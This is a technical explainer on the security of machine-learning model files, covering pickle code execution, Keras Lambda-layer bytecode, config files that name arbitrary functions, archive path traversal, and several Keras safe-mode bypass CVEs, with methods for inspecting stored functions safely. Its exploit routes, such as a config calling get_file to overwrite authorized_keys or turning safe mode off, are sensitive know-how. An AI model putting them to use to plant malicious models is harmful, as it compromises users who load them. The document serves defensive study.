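# Unsafe model files: code execution on loading, path traversal in archives, and inspection before loading

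## What a model file contains and what happens when it is loaded

A model file is a file or archive that stores a trained machine-learning model's numerical parameters, and often its structure and settings as well. People share these files on public sites, called hubs, so that others can use a model without training it again. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hugging Face Hub, one of the most popular, hosted over 2.1 million models.

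To use one of these models, a person downloads the file and calls one function. In Keras, a Python library for building neural networks, `keras.saving.load_model("model.keras")` returns a model ready for use. The function runs as part of the user's own program, so it can do anything the operating system allows the user to do, such as read documents and saved passwords, write to folders, open network connections, and start other programs. Loading a model needs very little of this access, but the operating system does not limit the function to what it needs. The loading function must therefore prevent the file's contents from controlling how those permissions are used.

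Loading a model file involves deserialisation, which means rebuilding objects in memory from stored bytes. This is unsafe when the bytes can determine which code runs, as they can in several common model formats.

### Weights, architecture and configuration

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, each of which multiplies, adds and transforms what it receives. The weights are the multipliers and offsets learned in training. The architecture is the kinds and sizes of the layers and how they connect. The configuration covers the remaining settings, such as the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights during training) and the function a layer applies to its output.

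The small example in Keras' *Whole model saving & loading* has one layer that turns three numbers into five, followed by a softmax, a function that rescales the five so that they add up to one. The layer's weights are twenty numbers, fifteen multipliers and five offsets, which do nothing until a program uses them. The softmax is a computation, so it needs code. A model file can contain that code, contain only the name of code already in the library, or leave the user to supply it. Which of these the format does largely determines how much control the file's author has over the machine that loads it.

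### Inside four common formats

A `.keras` file is a ZIP archive with a different extension. A listing in *save model*, a manual page for the R edition of the library, shows three members: `metadata.json`, `config.json` and `model.weights.h5`. According to TensorFlow's *Save, serialize, and export models*, the metadata file records information such as the current Keras version, while `config.json` holds the architecture and settings. Both use JSON, a plain-text notation for nested names and values that can be read in any text editor. The weights are stored in HDF5, a binary format for arrays and their attributes, which are short labelled values. By default, saving a model directly to Hugging Face Hub stores the same contents in an ordinary directory instead of a ZIP archive.

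Earlier versions of Keras saved a complete model, with its weights, architecture and training configuration, in a single HDF5 file with the extension `.h5`. Keras 3 still opens these files, though Digregorio and colleagues report that it displays a legacy-format warning. The extension doesn't show whether a file contains a complete model, because Keras's `save_weights` function also writes `.h5` files. These contain weights but no architecture, so the user has to build the model in code before loading them.

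PyTorch, the main library for developing new models, conventionally uses the file extensions `.pt` and `.pth`. Since version 1.6.0, `torch.save` has by default produced an uncompressed ZIP archive. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) describes its layout. The `data/` directory holds the raw numbers, `version` holds a version number, and `byteorder` records the order of the bytes within each number. The rest goes into `data.pkl`, a pickle. Pickle is Python's built-in format for storing objects, and its instructions can call functions while Python reads them.

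PyTorch users can save a whole model object or, as PyTorch's developers recommend, only the state dict, a table that pairs the name of each parameter with its array. In both cases the archive contains a pickle file, `data.pkl`, so even when a PyTorch file stores only weights, its safety depends on the software that loads it.

NVIDIA's NeMo toolkit uses TAR, the traditional Unix archive format. According to NVIDIA's *Checkpoint Formats*, a `.nemo` file contains settings in YAML (a text format with the same purpose as JSON), weights in a `.ckpt` file, and extras such as a language model's vocabulary files. An archive like this carries the risks of every file inside it, so the `.ckpt` file should be treated with as much suspicion as if it were distributed on its own.

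### Two distinctions between formats

Digregorio and colleagues sort model file formats by completeness and by how they record a model's structure. A self-contained file holds enough for one loading call to return a working model, whereas a weights-only file holds numerical parameters and leaves the user to supply the architecture code. To record structure, some formats, such as pickle, store code objects, meaning Python objects together with the instructions for rebuilding them. Others store a description, typically in JSON, and the library builds the model from that.

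| Model file | Completeness | Record of the structure |
|---|---|---|
| `.keras` | Self-contained | JSON description, sometimes with embedded code |
| `.h5`, complete model | Self-contained | Description, sometimes with embedded code |
| `.h5` from `save_weights` | Weights-only | None |
| PyTorch, whole model object | Self-contained, unless the model uses a custom class | Pickle |
| PyTorch, state dict | Weights-only | Pickle of names and arrays |
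| SafeTensors | Weights-only | None |

SafeTensors, a format Hugging Face released in 2022, encodes only weight values. In *PICKLEBALL*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) classify it as secure based on independent audits. The embedded code in the Keras rows comes from the Lambda layer, which wraps an arbitrary Python function and may store it as bytecode, Python's compiled form. A `.keras` file with such a layer contains code as well as a description of the model.

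Weights-only files give an attacker the fewest opportunities, but the user still has to trust the source of the architecture code. As Digregorio and colleagues point out, that code has to be obtained separately, and a model definition copied from an unknown repository can do anything a malicious pickle file can.

Pickle has been hard to replace. Kellas and colleagues examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that 44.9% still contained a pickle model in March 2025. Users downloaded repositories that offered only pickle models more than 400 million times a month. These figures measure exposure to the format, and nearly all the files are presumably harmless.

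### Why reading a pickle can call a function

Pickle can easily store numbers, strings and lists, but Python has no general way of knowing how to rebuild an instance of a class defined by a library, so pickle lets the author of the class specify how. When Python saves such an object, it calls the object's `__reduce__` method, which can return a callable (a function or a class) and a tuple of arguments. Python writes the callable's name and the arguments to the file. When it loads the file, it looks up the name, calls the callable with the arguments, and uses the return value as the restored object.

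Kellas and colleagues illustrate this with a tensor class whose `__reduce__` method returns a function for reading weights from disk and the name of the file to read. Loading the pickle calls that function on the user's machine. This design is sensible for a tensor, but nothing restricts the callable to functions that restore objects. The file's author doesn't even need to start from a real object, since anyone can write the bytes by hand.

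According to Python's *pickle*, the file contains the function's name but not its code, so the function must already exist on the machine that loads the file. This restriction is weak because every Python installation includes functions that delete files and start programs.

The mechanism is easiest to follow one instruction at a time. A pickle is a program for a small stack machine, in the words of the comments in the source code of Python's `pickletools` module, of which Android hosts a copy. The machine has a stack, which is a pile of objects that instructions take from and add to, and a numbered store called the memo. It executes its instructions, or opcodes, once each from first to last, without loops or conditions. When it reaches the opcode STOP, the object on top of the stack becomes the result. Here is a harmless pickle that stores an instruction to call `print` with the word "hello":

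```
opcode    argument          stack afterwards
GLOBAL    builtins print    print
MARK                        print, mark
STRING    'hello'           print, mark, 'hello'
TUPLE                       print, ('hello',)
REDUCE                      None
STOP                        (empty)
```

GLOBAL names a module and an object inside it. Python imports the module if necessary and puts the function `print` on the stack. The next three opcodes pack the word "hello" into a tuple of arguments. REDUCE then takes the function and the tuple off the stack, calls the function with those arguments, and puts the return value in their place. The call prints "hello" on the user's screen, even though the user called only the loading function. `print` returns `None`, Python's empty value, so STOP passes `None`, instead of a model, back to the program that loaded the file.

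A legitimate pickle often contains the same sequence, with a class or a rebuilding function where this one has `print`. A pickle that contains REDUCE is therefore not necessarily malicious, and a reader has to check which name GLOBAL fetched. Newer pickles may use STACK_GLOBAL, which takes the module and object names from the stack. Other opcodes, such as NEWOBJ and BUILD, create instances and set their state, and can run methods of the class. Python's `pickletools` module can print all of a pickle's opcodes without executing them.

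Up to Python 2.2, the REDUCE opcode refused to call a plain function unless someone had registered it as a safe constructor or marked it as safe for unpickling. Python 2.3 removed this check because, according to comments in the source, nobody had done enough security analysis to guarantee that loading an untrusted pickle was safe, and no use case justified the effort.

Since then, Python's unpickler has by default imported any class or function that the data names. Python's manual demonstrates the consequence with a hand-made pickle that passes a harmless `echo` command to `os.system`, a function that runs text as an operating-system command. A program can restore a check by overriding `find_class`, the method that looks up names, so that it accepts only those on an allowlist. PyTorch does something similar when its `weights_only` option is on, which has been the default since version 2.6.

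### How a JSON description can have the same effect

JSON has no opcodes. Parsing it produces text, numbers, true or false values, lists and nested tables, and Python's manual notes that deserialising untrusted JSON "does not in itself" open the way to arbitrary code. The qualification matters, because a model loader goes on to do something with the text. In simplified form, the entry for a layer in `config.json` looks like this:

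```
{"module": "keras.layers",
 "class_name": "Dense",
 "config": {"units": 5, "activation": "softmax"}}
```

To build the layer, Keras imports the module `keras.layers`, fetches the class `Dense` from it, and creates an instance with the values under `config`. In a pickle, GLOBAL does the import and lookup, and REDUCE makes the call. If the loader accepts any module and any name, whoever writes the JSON text can choose which function is called, just as whoever writes a pickle can.

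Digregorio and colleagues found that a `config.json` could name a function from outside Keras, including one that starts other programs, and Keras would treat it as a layer and call it during loading. Once the loader had confirmed that the name resolved to a Python function, it made no further checks, including of which module the function came from. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-1550 (a CVE is the public identifier of a disclosed vulnerability). Keras 3.9 added an allowlist that limits imports to a small set of trusted modules, mostly Keras's own.

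The same researchers found a subtler version of the problem in Skops, a library for saving models from the machine-learning package scikit-learn. A `.skops` file is also a ZIP archive with a JSON description inside, and Skops shows the user any types that it does not already trust before it loads them. For one kind of entry, Skops validated a module name and a function name together but then always fetched the function from Python's `operator` module, so the function that ran could differ from the one the user had approved. Version 0.12.0 fixed this flaw (CVE-2025-54412) by requiring the module name to be `operator`. In all, the team reported six previously unknown flaws in Keras and Skops, each of which allowed code execution during loading, in formats whose developers had presented them as the safer choice.

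Model descriptions can be safer than pickles, depending on whether the names in them select from a fixed set or from everything that Python can import. XGBoost, a library for decision-tree models, also saves JSON, but its own code supplies the fixed structure of its models, so the file does not need to name any code to load. ONNX, an exchange format for models, limits a file to a set of predefined operators, optionally extended by external libraries, and Digregorio and colleagues think arbitrary code execution is unlikely there. A fixed set is safe only if the operations in it are harmless. TensorFlow's SavedModel format stores a graph of operations, and TensorFlow's developers describe it as insecure for untrusted models. Kellas and colleagues judge the danger in SavedModel and ONNX to be confined to specific settings, and they know of no real attacks that used either.

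### What the attacker controls

Digregorio and colleagues assume an attacker who can create, alter and distribute model files, either by uploading them to a hub as if they were legitimate models or by sending them privately. This attacker has no access to the victim's machine and cannot influence its settings or the options the victim passes to the loader, so the attack depends on the victim loading or unpacking the file. The loader's default settings therefore matter a great deal, since most people will never change them.

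Digregorio and colleagues cite earlier work that found 91 malicious models in three months of monitoring Hugging Face. Kellas and colleagues report that such files, when loaded, have collected system details, stolen credentials, and opened connections through which attackers can issue commands. By April 2025 the security company Protect AI had flagged 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues across 51,700 models, but the suspicious issues are only scanner findings, and many may be harmless. None of the checks on loading address the separate problem of a model that loads cleanly and then gives deliberately wrong answers.

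The two results that matter here are code execution during loading and a write outside the intended directory. Every entry in a ZIP or TAR archive has its own name, and an unpacker that uses those names without checking them can put a file somewhere the user never chose. This is path traversal, or Zip Slip, the name under which the security company Snyk publicised it in June 2018. Model files are exposed to it because many of them are archives, and because a one-line loading function hides the unpacking from the user, as huntr's *Pivoting Archive Slip Bugs into High-Value AI/ML Bounties* observes (huntr pays researchers for reports of flaws in machine-learning software). Unpacking by hand is no safer in principle. NVIDIA's page suggests extracting a `.nemo` file with the ordinary `tar` command to look inside, which is reasonable for one's own file but risky for a stranger's.

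Overwriting a file through path traversal leads to code execution only if something later runs that file. Snyk's *zip slip vulnerability cheat sheet* says the attacker can trigger the overwritten file remotely or wait for the system or the user to run it. For example, a model archive could overwrite a script that the user runs every morning. The model would load without an error and might work normally. The next morning, the script would run the attacker's commands with the user's full permissions, and the user would have little reason to connect them with a model downloaded the day before.

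## Recognising code in a Keras Lambda layer

When a model needs a small calculation for which Keras has no ready-made layer, the model's author can use a Lambda layer to put a Python function between the other layers. The Keras documentation page *Lambda layer* recommends it for simple operations and quick experiments.

Scaling is a typical use. Image files usually store the brightness of a pixel as a number from 0 to 255, and networks tend to learn better from smaller numbers, so an author might begin an image model with this layer:

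```
keras.layers.Lambda(lambda x: x / 255.0)
```

Python's `lambda` keyword creates a function without a name. For example, `lambda x: x / 255` returns `x` divided by 255. When the author saves a model that uses this function in a Lambda layer, Keras has to save the function too, and it would store a malicious function in the file in the same way.

### From a function to text in config.json

Python compiles a function into a code object before running it. The code object holds the bytecode instructions and tables of the constants they use, the function's argument names, and the names the function looks up elsewhere, such as `print`. For the scaling function, the constants include 255.0 and the table of outside names is empty.

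To save the function, Keras calls a helper named `func_dump`, whose source appears in Keras (2021). It passes the code object to marshal, the Python module that writes Python's internal values as bytes. Python uses the same format for `.pyc` files, in which it caches compiled modules. JSON can't hold raw bytes, so `func_dump` converts them to base64, which writes every three bytes as four printable characters. It returns this text along with the default values of the function's arguments and its closure, meaning any values the function captured from the code around it. In Keras 3 the layer's entry in `config.json` then looks roughly like this:

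```
{"module": "keras.layers",
 "class_name": "Lambda",
 "config": {
   "name": "lambda",
   "function": {
     "class_name": "__lambda__",
     "config": {"code": "4wEAAAAA...",
                "defaults": null,
                "closure": null}},
   "arguments": {}}}
```

The string under `code` contains the whole function and would run to a few hundred characters. Its first characters encode a byte that marks a code object, followed by the argument count, which is one.

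If safe mode doesn't stop a Lambda layer from loading, Keras calls `func_load`, which decodes the base64 text into bytes, uses marshal to rebuild the code object, and combines that object with a dictionary of global names to make a function again. Python adds its built-in functions to the dictionary, including those that import modules and open files, so the dictionary does not restrict what the function can do.

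Keras versions before 2.1.2 wrote the marshalled bytes as escaped text without base64, and `func_load` still tries decoding them that way if base64 decoding fails. An analyst with a very old `.h5` file may also have to decode the escaped text.

### Embedded bytecode and references to named functions

The author could have given the function a name and passed that to the layer:

```
def scale_pixels(x):
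    return x / 255.0

keras.layers.Lambda(scale_pixels)
```

Keras 3 then stores only a reference:

```
"function": {
  "module": "builtins",
  "class_name": "function",
  "config": "scale_pixels",
  "registered_name": "function"}
```

Here `builtins` is the module of Python's function type, so the entry gives the function's name but not where its author defined it. The entry also contains no bytecode, so to load the model, the user needs a copy of the function and has to pass it to Keras, for example with `custom_objects={"scale_pixels": scale_pixels}`.

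Keras 2 would save the same named function as bytecode. The layer's source in Keras (2024), from the Keras 2 series, checks whether the function belongs to Python's `LambdaType`, which is another name for the type of every function written in Python, named or not. Only other callables, such as functions built into Python itself, are saved by name. TensorFlow Probability, a statistics library, copies the Lambda layer's way of saving functions, but TensorFlow's *tfp.layers.util.serialize_function* describes a narrower rule, with bytecode for anonymous functions and a name for named ones.

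A harmless layer that a programmer posted on Zenn, a Japanese site for technical articles, confirms this. Its `function_type` is `lambda`, but the base64 text decodes to a code object for a named function, `retinex_cau`.

| | Embedded bytecode | Reference to a named function |
|---|---|---|
| Keras 3 | `"class_name": "__lambda__"` | `"class_name": "function"` |
| Keras 2 | `"function_type": "lambda"` | `"function_type": "function"` |
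| Where the code comes from | The model file | The user's machine |

A reference can still be dangerous because, as Digregorio and colleagues found, it could name a function outside Keras before version 3.9. An analyst should therefore read the module and function name, and the layer's `arguments`, which Keras passes to the function along with the layer's input. For example, a reference to a function in an operating-system module does not belong in a model that scales pixels.

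A Lambda layer's `output_shape` and `mask` settings can also be functions, and Keras 2 restores them through the same routine as the layer's main function. Stored bytecode can also occur outside Lambda layers. In Keras' *Object config serialization and deserialization logic*, the Keras 3 source file that writes these entries, any anonymous function gets the `__lambda__` marker, with its bytecode under `value` instead of `code`. An analyst should therefore search the whole configuration for the marker, including the training settings. When Keras 3 saves such a function, it warns that the result is unsafe and recommends a named function.

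### When the function runs

Rebuilding a function doesn't run it, but loading a model usually runs the function too. Loading a model just to look at its layers is therefore unsafe, even if the user never gives it any data.

The layer's `call` method passes the input to the stored function. Keras uses `call` both when the model makes predictions and when it rebuilds the model. The configuration of a Functional model, whose layers form a graph, lists which layers feed which. To restore those connections, Keras calls each layer on a placeholder that has a shape and a number type but no values. As a result, the functions in the file run at load time, as the software security company JFrog describes in *Is TensorFlow Keras “Safe Mode” Actually Safe?* (2025).

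Simpler models behave the same way. *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025), an entry in OSV's public vulnerability database, describes a Sequential model (a plain stack of layers) in an `.h5` file. Its Lambda function ran during the call to `load_model`, without the user requesting a prediction.

When Keras calls the function early, it is often just to find the shape of the layer's output. If the author hasn't stated that shape, Keras 2 works it out by running the layer. A comment in the source describes this as always safe because Lambda layers lack side effects such as adding a term to the training loss. That is reasonable as far as training goes, but it doesn't make it safe to run a function written by a stranger.

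The function runs again at inference, when the model processes real data. TensorFlow normally records a model's operations once and reuses the recording, so a plain Python statement such as `print` may run only during the recording, not for every batch. Some models may also wait to call the function until they receive data. Since the file's author controls these details, the recipient should assume that loading the model runs the function.

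### The first official warning

The first official warning was *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (VU#253266, CVE-2024-3660). The CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws from Carnegie Mellon University, released it on 16 April 2024. The warning describes an attacker who adds a Lambda layer to a popular model, saves it and redistributes it. Anyone who loads the altered copy runs the attacker's code.

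Keras versions before 2.13 loaded the bytecode stored in a Lambda layer without any check. Version 2.13 introduced safe mode, which by default raises an error when a `.keras` file contains a stored lambda. The check covered only `.keras` files, so functions stored in the older `.h5` format or in TensorFlow's SavedModel format could still load.

The main advice in the warning is to upgrade to Keras 2.13 or later and leave safe mode on. That isn't enough by itself, because the sender chooses the file format. Safe mode gave no protection for `.h5` files even in an up-to-date copy of Keras 2, and Keras 3 ignored the setting for these files until version 3.11.3, according to OSV.

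The centre's other advice is more demanding:

- Users should take models only from trusted sources, check their behaviour before deployment, and treat them as they would any other third-party software. They should both load and save models in the `.keras` format. Anyone who has to stay on an older version should run it in a sandbox that contains nothing valuable.
- Sites that distribute models should prefer the latest safe formats. They should scan uploads for features that are unsafe to deserialise, and then either block those models or flag them so that users can investigate.
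- Model authors should upgrade, avoid such features, and build only on base models from trusted sources. Where possible they should choose formats that cannot carry code the user hasn't explicitly imported.

Checking a model's behaviour is sensible, but it requires loading the model, which may be enough to run an attacker's code. For a file from a stranger, this check also belongs inside the sandbox.

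Google, which maintains TensorFlow, did not accept that this was a vulnerability. It pointed to TensorFlow's security policy, which equates using an untrusted model with running untrusted code. The CERT Coordination Center published the warning anyway so that users would have a CVE to act on, though the warning lists Google as "Not Affected". CERT argued that many newcomers download models from public hubs and may assume that a trusted library runs only its own code, or that a loaded model only computes predictions.

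Google had documented the behaviour, as it said, but few people read a library's security policy before calling `load_model`. A CVE, however, appears in the tools that companies use to find outdated packages.

### Reading a stored function without running it

The analyst should take the text of a suspicious function directly from `config.json`, or from the `model_config` attribute of an `.h5` file, without using Keras. The programmer on Zenn printed the configuration from a model already in memory, which is fine for one's own model but too late for a stranger's. Rebuilding only the Lambda layer is no better, because several Keras 3 releases restored the bytecode without applying safe mode when a program did this (OSV, *PYSEC-2026-3631*, 2026).

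Base64 decoding is harmless and reveals a lot, because marshal leaves ordinary text readable among the binary data. Module names, web addresses and file paths may be visible in a plain text viewer. Finding nothing alarming does not show that the code is safe, since a function can build strings while it runs.

The next step is disassembly, which lists the bytecode instructions in readable form:

```
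import base64, marshal, dis
code = marshal.loads(base64.b64decode(text))
dis.dis(code)
```

`marshal.loads` rebuilds the code object, and `dis` prints its instructions. Nothing here calls the function. For the scaling layer, Python 3.12 gives the following, apart from a bookkeeping instruction at the start:

```
LOAD_FAST      x
LOAD_CONST     255.0
BINARY_OP      /
RETURN_VALUE
```

The function puts `x` and 255.0 on the stack, divides one by the other, and returns the result. If the author had also made the function print a greeting, the listing would begin differently:

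```
LOAD_GLOBAL    print
LOAD_CONST     'hello'
CALL           1 argument
POP_TOP
LOAD_FAST      x
LOAD_CONST     255.0
BINARY_OP      /
RETURN_VALUE
```

LOAD_GLOBAL fetches a function from outside the stored one, CALL runs it, and POP_TOP discards what it returned. The arithmetic that follows is unchanged, so the extra call would not affect the model's predictions. An analyst looks mainly for instructions that import modules or look up outside names, and checks whether the layer needs them for its purpose. The analyst also checks any functions defined inside the stored one, which `dis` lists too.

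An import doesn't prove bad intent. According to TensorFlow's *tfp.layers.util.deserialize_function*, a restored function loses access to the code that surrounded it, so it has to import any modules it needs. Importing TensorFlow or NumPy is therefore ordinary, but importing a module that starts programs or opens network connections would need a very good explanation.

For the layer from Zenn, such a reading is conclusive. Its table of outside names is empty, and its constants are 1, 0.00001, 4 and Python's `None`. The instructions only subtract the first channel of an image from 1, add 0.00001 (presumably to avoid division by zero), and divide the other three channels by the result. The code object also contains the path of the source file in the author's home directory, a small leak that authors of Lambda layers may not expect.

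Python's developers wrote marshal to read data that Python had produced, and the Python manual advises against using it on untrusted data. Malformed bytes can crash the interpreter, and a carefully made input might cause more serious harm. The analyst should therefore run `marshal.loads` in a disposable virtual machine with no network connection, credentials or other valuable files. Since Python 3.13, setting the function's `allow_code` option to false makes it reject code objects. This helps programs that expect only data, but not an analyst who wants to see the code.

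Decompilers reconstruct source code from bytecode, and many people find source code easier to read. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024), the study that found the 91 malicious models on Hugging Face, used decompilers to recover the source code of functions stored in Lambda layers. Its system, MalHug, opens the `.h5` file with an HDF5 library, parses the JSON description and picks out any Lambda layers. A `.pyc` file consists of a short header, which identifies the Python version, followed by a marshalled code object. The stored function lacks only the header, so MalHug adds one and passes the result to ordinary `.pyc` decompilers. The researchers found 72 Lambda layers this way and counted 15 models that used them maliciously, so a Lambda layer is worth reading but doesn't prove that a model is malicious.

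The header must match the Python version that compiled the function. In a `.keras` file, `metadata.json` records the Keras version but not the Python version, so the analyst may have to try the Python versions in use at the time. Decompilers tend to lag behind new Python releases. When one fails or produces nonsense, the disassembly is better evidence. Python can run a `.pyc` file with a restored header, so the analyst should open it only with the decompiler.

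### What authors can use instead

For pixel scaling, Keras already has a `Rescaling` layer, which needs only a number in the configuration. An author whose calculation has no such equivalent can write a custom layer and register it:

```
@keras.saving.register_keras_serializable(package="example")
class ScalePixels(keras.layers.Layer):
    def __init__(self, divisor, **kwargs):
        super().__init__(**kwargs)
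        self.divisor = divisor

    def call(self, inputs):
        return inputs / self.divisor

    def get_config(self):
        return {**super().get_config(), "divisor": self.divisor}
```

The first line registers the class with Keras under the name `example>ScalePixels`. `call` does the arithmetic, and `get_config` returns the settings that Keras should save. If the author keeps the class in a file called `my_layers.py`, the entry in the model file is short, even with every setting shown except the ones all layers share:

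```
{"module": "my_layers",
 "class_name": "ScalePixels",
 "config": {"divisor": 255.0},
 "registered_name": "example>ScalePixels"}
```

According to Keras' *Serialization and saving*, a `.keras` file doesn't store the Python code of custom objects, so `load_model` needs access to their definitions. The author distributes `my_layers.py` separately, and the user imports it before loading the model. The user still has to trust that code, but it arrives as source that they can read before importing and compare with later versions. An existing model needs no retraining, because the scaling function has no weights.

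Even authors who don't worry about attackers have reason to switch, because bytecode is specific to a version of Python. Keras' developers advise loading a Lambda layer only in the environment that saved it. Lightrun's *Bad marshal data when loading model*, a copy of a Keras bug report, describes a user who saved a model under Python 2.7, tried to load it under Python 3, and got the error "bad marshal data (unknown type code)". The layer from Zenn stores its instructions in a layout that Python abandoned in version 3.6, so a current version of Python could not run its function, even though the function is harmless. A model that depended on it would need the old version of Python or a rewritten layer.

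Lambda layers can also leave variables untrained. The Keras 2 edition of Keras' *Lambda layer* gives the example of a function that multiplies its input by `scale`, a variable defined outside the layer. Keras doesn't count `scale` among the layer's trainable weights, so training never adjusts it. If a custom layer creates the variable as one of its own weights, Keras will train it and save its value with the rest of the model.

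## Relying on Keras safe mode and knowing where it has failed

The recipient of a model cannot control whether its author used a Lambda layer, but can control the `safe_mode` option of `load_model`, which was added in Keras 2.13 and is on by default.

### What safe mode promises and what it checks

Keras's documentation, which Digregorio and colleagues quote, says the safe mode option controls "whether to disallow unsafe lambda deserialization" and that loading a model with it off could run arbitrary code. The option applies only to the "Keras v3 model format", meaning `.keras` files. The "v3" is the version of the format, and Keras 2.13 can already read it.

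The guarantee for Keras safe mode covers only functions stored as lambdas, which is less than the name suggests. It doesn't mean that a model is safe to load when the option is on, although a reader could easily draw that conclusion from the warning about turning it off.

When a user loads a `.keras` file, Keras reads `config.json` and turns each of its nested entries into a Python object. If an entry's `class_name` is `__lambda__` and safe mode is on, Keras stops loading with an error before it decodes the bytecode. JFrog shows from the source code that the Lambda layer makes the same check on the function it wraps.

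The error message lists two ways to continue: loading the model again with `safe_mode=False`, or calling `keras.config.enable_unsafe_deserialization()`, which turns the check off for every later load in the same program.

In effect, safe mode began as a denylist with one item on it. Keras built any entry without the `__lambda__` marker as usual.

### Functions that were already on the user's machine

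CVE-2025-1550 broke the assumption that dangerous code has to arrive inside the file. A configuration can name a function that the user already has, and such an entry has no `__lambda__` marker. Here is a harmless example, as the function of a Lambda layer:

```
"function": {
  "module": "pprint",
  "class_name": "function",
  "config": "pprint"}
```

`pprint` is a standard Python function that prints a value. Before version 3.9, Keras would import its module, fetch the function, and call it with the layer's input while rebuilding the model, even with safe mode on. The same lookup would also fetch a function that starts programs.

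JFrog points out that a Lambda layer used in this way always passes its input, an array, as the first argument and everything else by name, so an attacker needed a function that accepted an array first and did something useful with the other arguments. JFrog found one in Python's standard library, so the restriction made the attack less convenient but did not prevent it.

Keras 3.9, released in March 2025, added the missing check on where a function came from. The check accepts a function only if the part of its module name before the first dot is `keras`, `keras_hub`, `keras_cv` or `keras_nlp`, so it would refuse `pprint`.

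CVE-2025-8747 arose because the new allowlist treated everything in Keras's packages as safe for an untrusted model to call. One function in those packages, `keras.utils.get_file`, downloads a file from a web address into a folder, and programmers use it to fetch datasets. An attacker could name this function in a model's configuration and supply both the address and the folder. Loading the model would then download the attacker's file into that folder.

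OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3* (2025) gives the example of an attacker replacing the `authorized_keys` file, which lists the keys that can be used to log in to an account remotely over SSH. By putting their own key in the file, the attacker could log in as the user. This attack needs no Python code in the model, so safe mode had nothing to detect.

JFrog described this route on 12 March 2025, eight days after the release of Keras 3.9. The advisory followed on 12 August and covers every release from 3.0.0 to 3.10.0. Upgrading to 3.9 because of the first CVE therefore blocked only the easiest route and left this one open.

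In CVE-2025-9906, the same gap let a model file turn off safe mode itself. Keras keeps the setting in the memory of the running program, and its developers had assumed that only the user would change it. But `enable_unsafe_deserialization` is an ordinary Keras function, so it passed the allowlist, and a configuration could call it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9906* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that the entry turning safe mode off had to come before the entry holding a stored lambda in the same file. Keras then accepted the lambda, even if the user had set `safe_mode=True`.

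Digregorio and colleagues demonstrated the attack with a different internal function, which sets Keras's global values, and stressed that this was one of several possible paths. They and JFrog independently found that Keras's own functions could be reused in an attack, so the gap was probably not hard to find.

Keras 3.11.0 closed both flaws by checking an object's type as well as its origin. Anything the loader fetches from an imported module must now be a `KerasSaveable`, the base class for layers and other savable parts of a model, so the loader rejects download functions. Keras also put several of its internal utilities on a denylist. JFrog had suggested going further, with options to refuse every Lambda layer or let users list the functions a Lambda layer may call.

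### The option that did nothing for .h5 files

An attacker could exploit CVE-2025-9905 without choosing a function carefully. `load_model` opens both `.keras` and `.h5` files, so users could reasonably assume that its options applied to both. But when the file name ended in `.h5` or `.hdf5`, `load_model` sent the file to an older loading routine without passing `safe_mode`, and that routine rebuilt any stored function. Keras gave no error or warning that it had ignored the option.

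This was arguably documented behaviour, since the documentation limits the option to the `.keras` format. The researcher who reported the flaw accepted this in the advisory on OSV, but considered it a poor way to treat a security setting. He had asked several colleagues what they would expect when loading an `.h5` file with safe mode on, and none expected Keras to ignore the option silently, even after reading the documentation. They were all security researchers, so ordinary users probably wouldn't expect it either, though he asked only a few people.

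He proposed that Keras raise an error when someone loaded an `.h5` file with safe mode on. The developers went further, and since version 3.11.3 Keras has passed the setting to the older routine, which applies the newer routine's restrictions on Lambda layers, including those added in 3.11.0.

Keras 2 never received this fix, so its users should treat every `.h5` file from a stranger as code.

### Layers that load something else

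Each Keras layer has a `from_config` method, which rebuilds the layer from its saved settings. Most of these methods only read numbers and names, but a few open a model stored in another format inside the Keras file. Safe mode helps with those only if the developers added a check to each one.

`TorchModuleWrapper` is a layer that lets a Keras model contain a piece of a PyTorch model. Its `from_config` method decoded the PyTorch part and passed it to `torch.load` with `weights_only=False`, which overrode PyTorch's newer, restricted default and allowed any pickle to load. The allowlist accepted the layer because it belongs to Keras, so a `.keras` file could carry a malicious pickle inside it.

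This flaw, CVE-2025-49655, affects versions 3.11.0 to 3.11.2, according to *Unsafe deserialization function leads to code execution when loading a Keras model*, a report from HiddenLayer, the AI security company that found it. Version 3.11.0, which fixed the two previous flaws, was thus the first to contain this one. According to *CVE-2025-49655*, an analysis of the patch by the security company Miggo, the method loaded the PyTorch module without any safety check, even with safe mode on. Version 3.11.3 added the check.

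The timeline in HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025) shows the risk of waiting for public warnings before upgrading. HiddenLayer reported the flaw on 30 July 2025, and Keras published the fix on 13 August. The public disclosure came on 17 October, after a request to coordinate it went unanswered. In the two months between the fix and the disclosure, users who upgraded only in response to advisories had no warning that Keras 3.11.2 was dangerous.

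HiddenLayer scored the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity, while OSV gives the download flaw 8.8. HiddenLayer's score is higher partly because it assumed that an attack needs no action by the user. Both flaws require a person or a program to load the model first, so the scores are a poor guide to which flaw matters more to someone with a suspicious file.

CVE-2026-12481 concerns programs that rebuild a layer without calling `load_model`. While `load_model` runs, Keras records that safe mode is on. Outside that call, the recorded value may be `None` because nobody has set it, and Python treats `None` as false in a simple test. The Lambda layer used such a test, so it handled an unset safe mode as if the user had turned it off.

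Corgea, a software security company, compared the source code before and after the fix. The results for a stored lambda outside `load_model` were these:

| Safe mode setting | Meaning | Keras 3.14.1 | Keras 3.15.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `True` | On | Refuses | Refuses |
| `False` | Turned off deliberately | Rebuilds the function | Rebuilds the function |
| `None` | Never set | Rebuilds the function | Refuses |

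The calls at risk include `keras.layers.deserialize`, which builds a layer from a configuration, and `keras.models.clone_model`, which copies a model. Corgea suggests looking for them in notebooks, conversion jobs and automated tests. An inspection tool that rebuilds single layers is exposed to the same risk.

The sources disagree about which versions have this flaw. Corgea found the faulty line in 3.14.1 and treats 3.14.0 and 3.14.1 as affected. OSV lists every version before 3.12.3, and every version from 3.13.0 up to but not including 3.15.0. OSV's range includes releases that predate safe mode, so it was probably set by a rule about version numbers rather than by checking each release. It is still the better range to act on, because Corgea's evidence doesn't show that older versions are unaffected.

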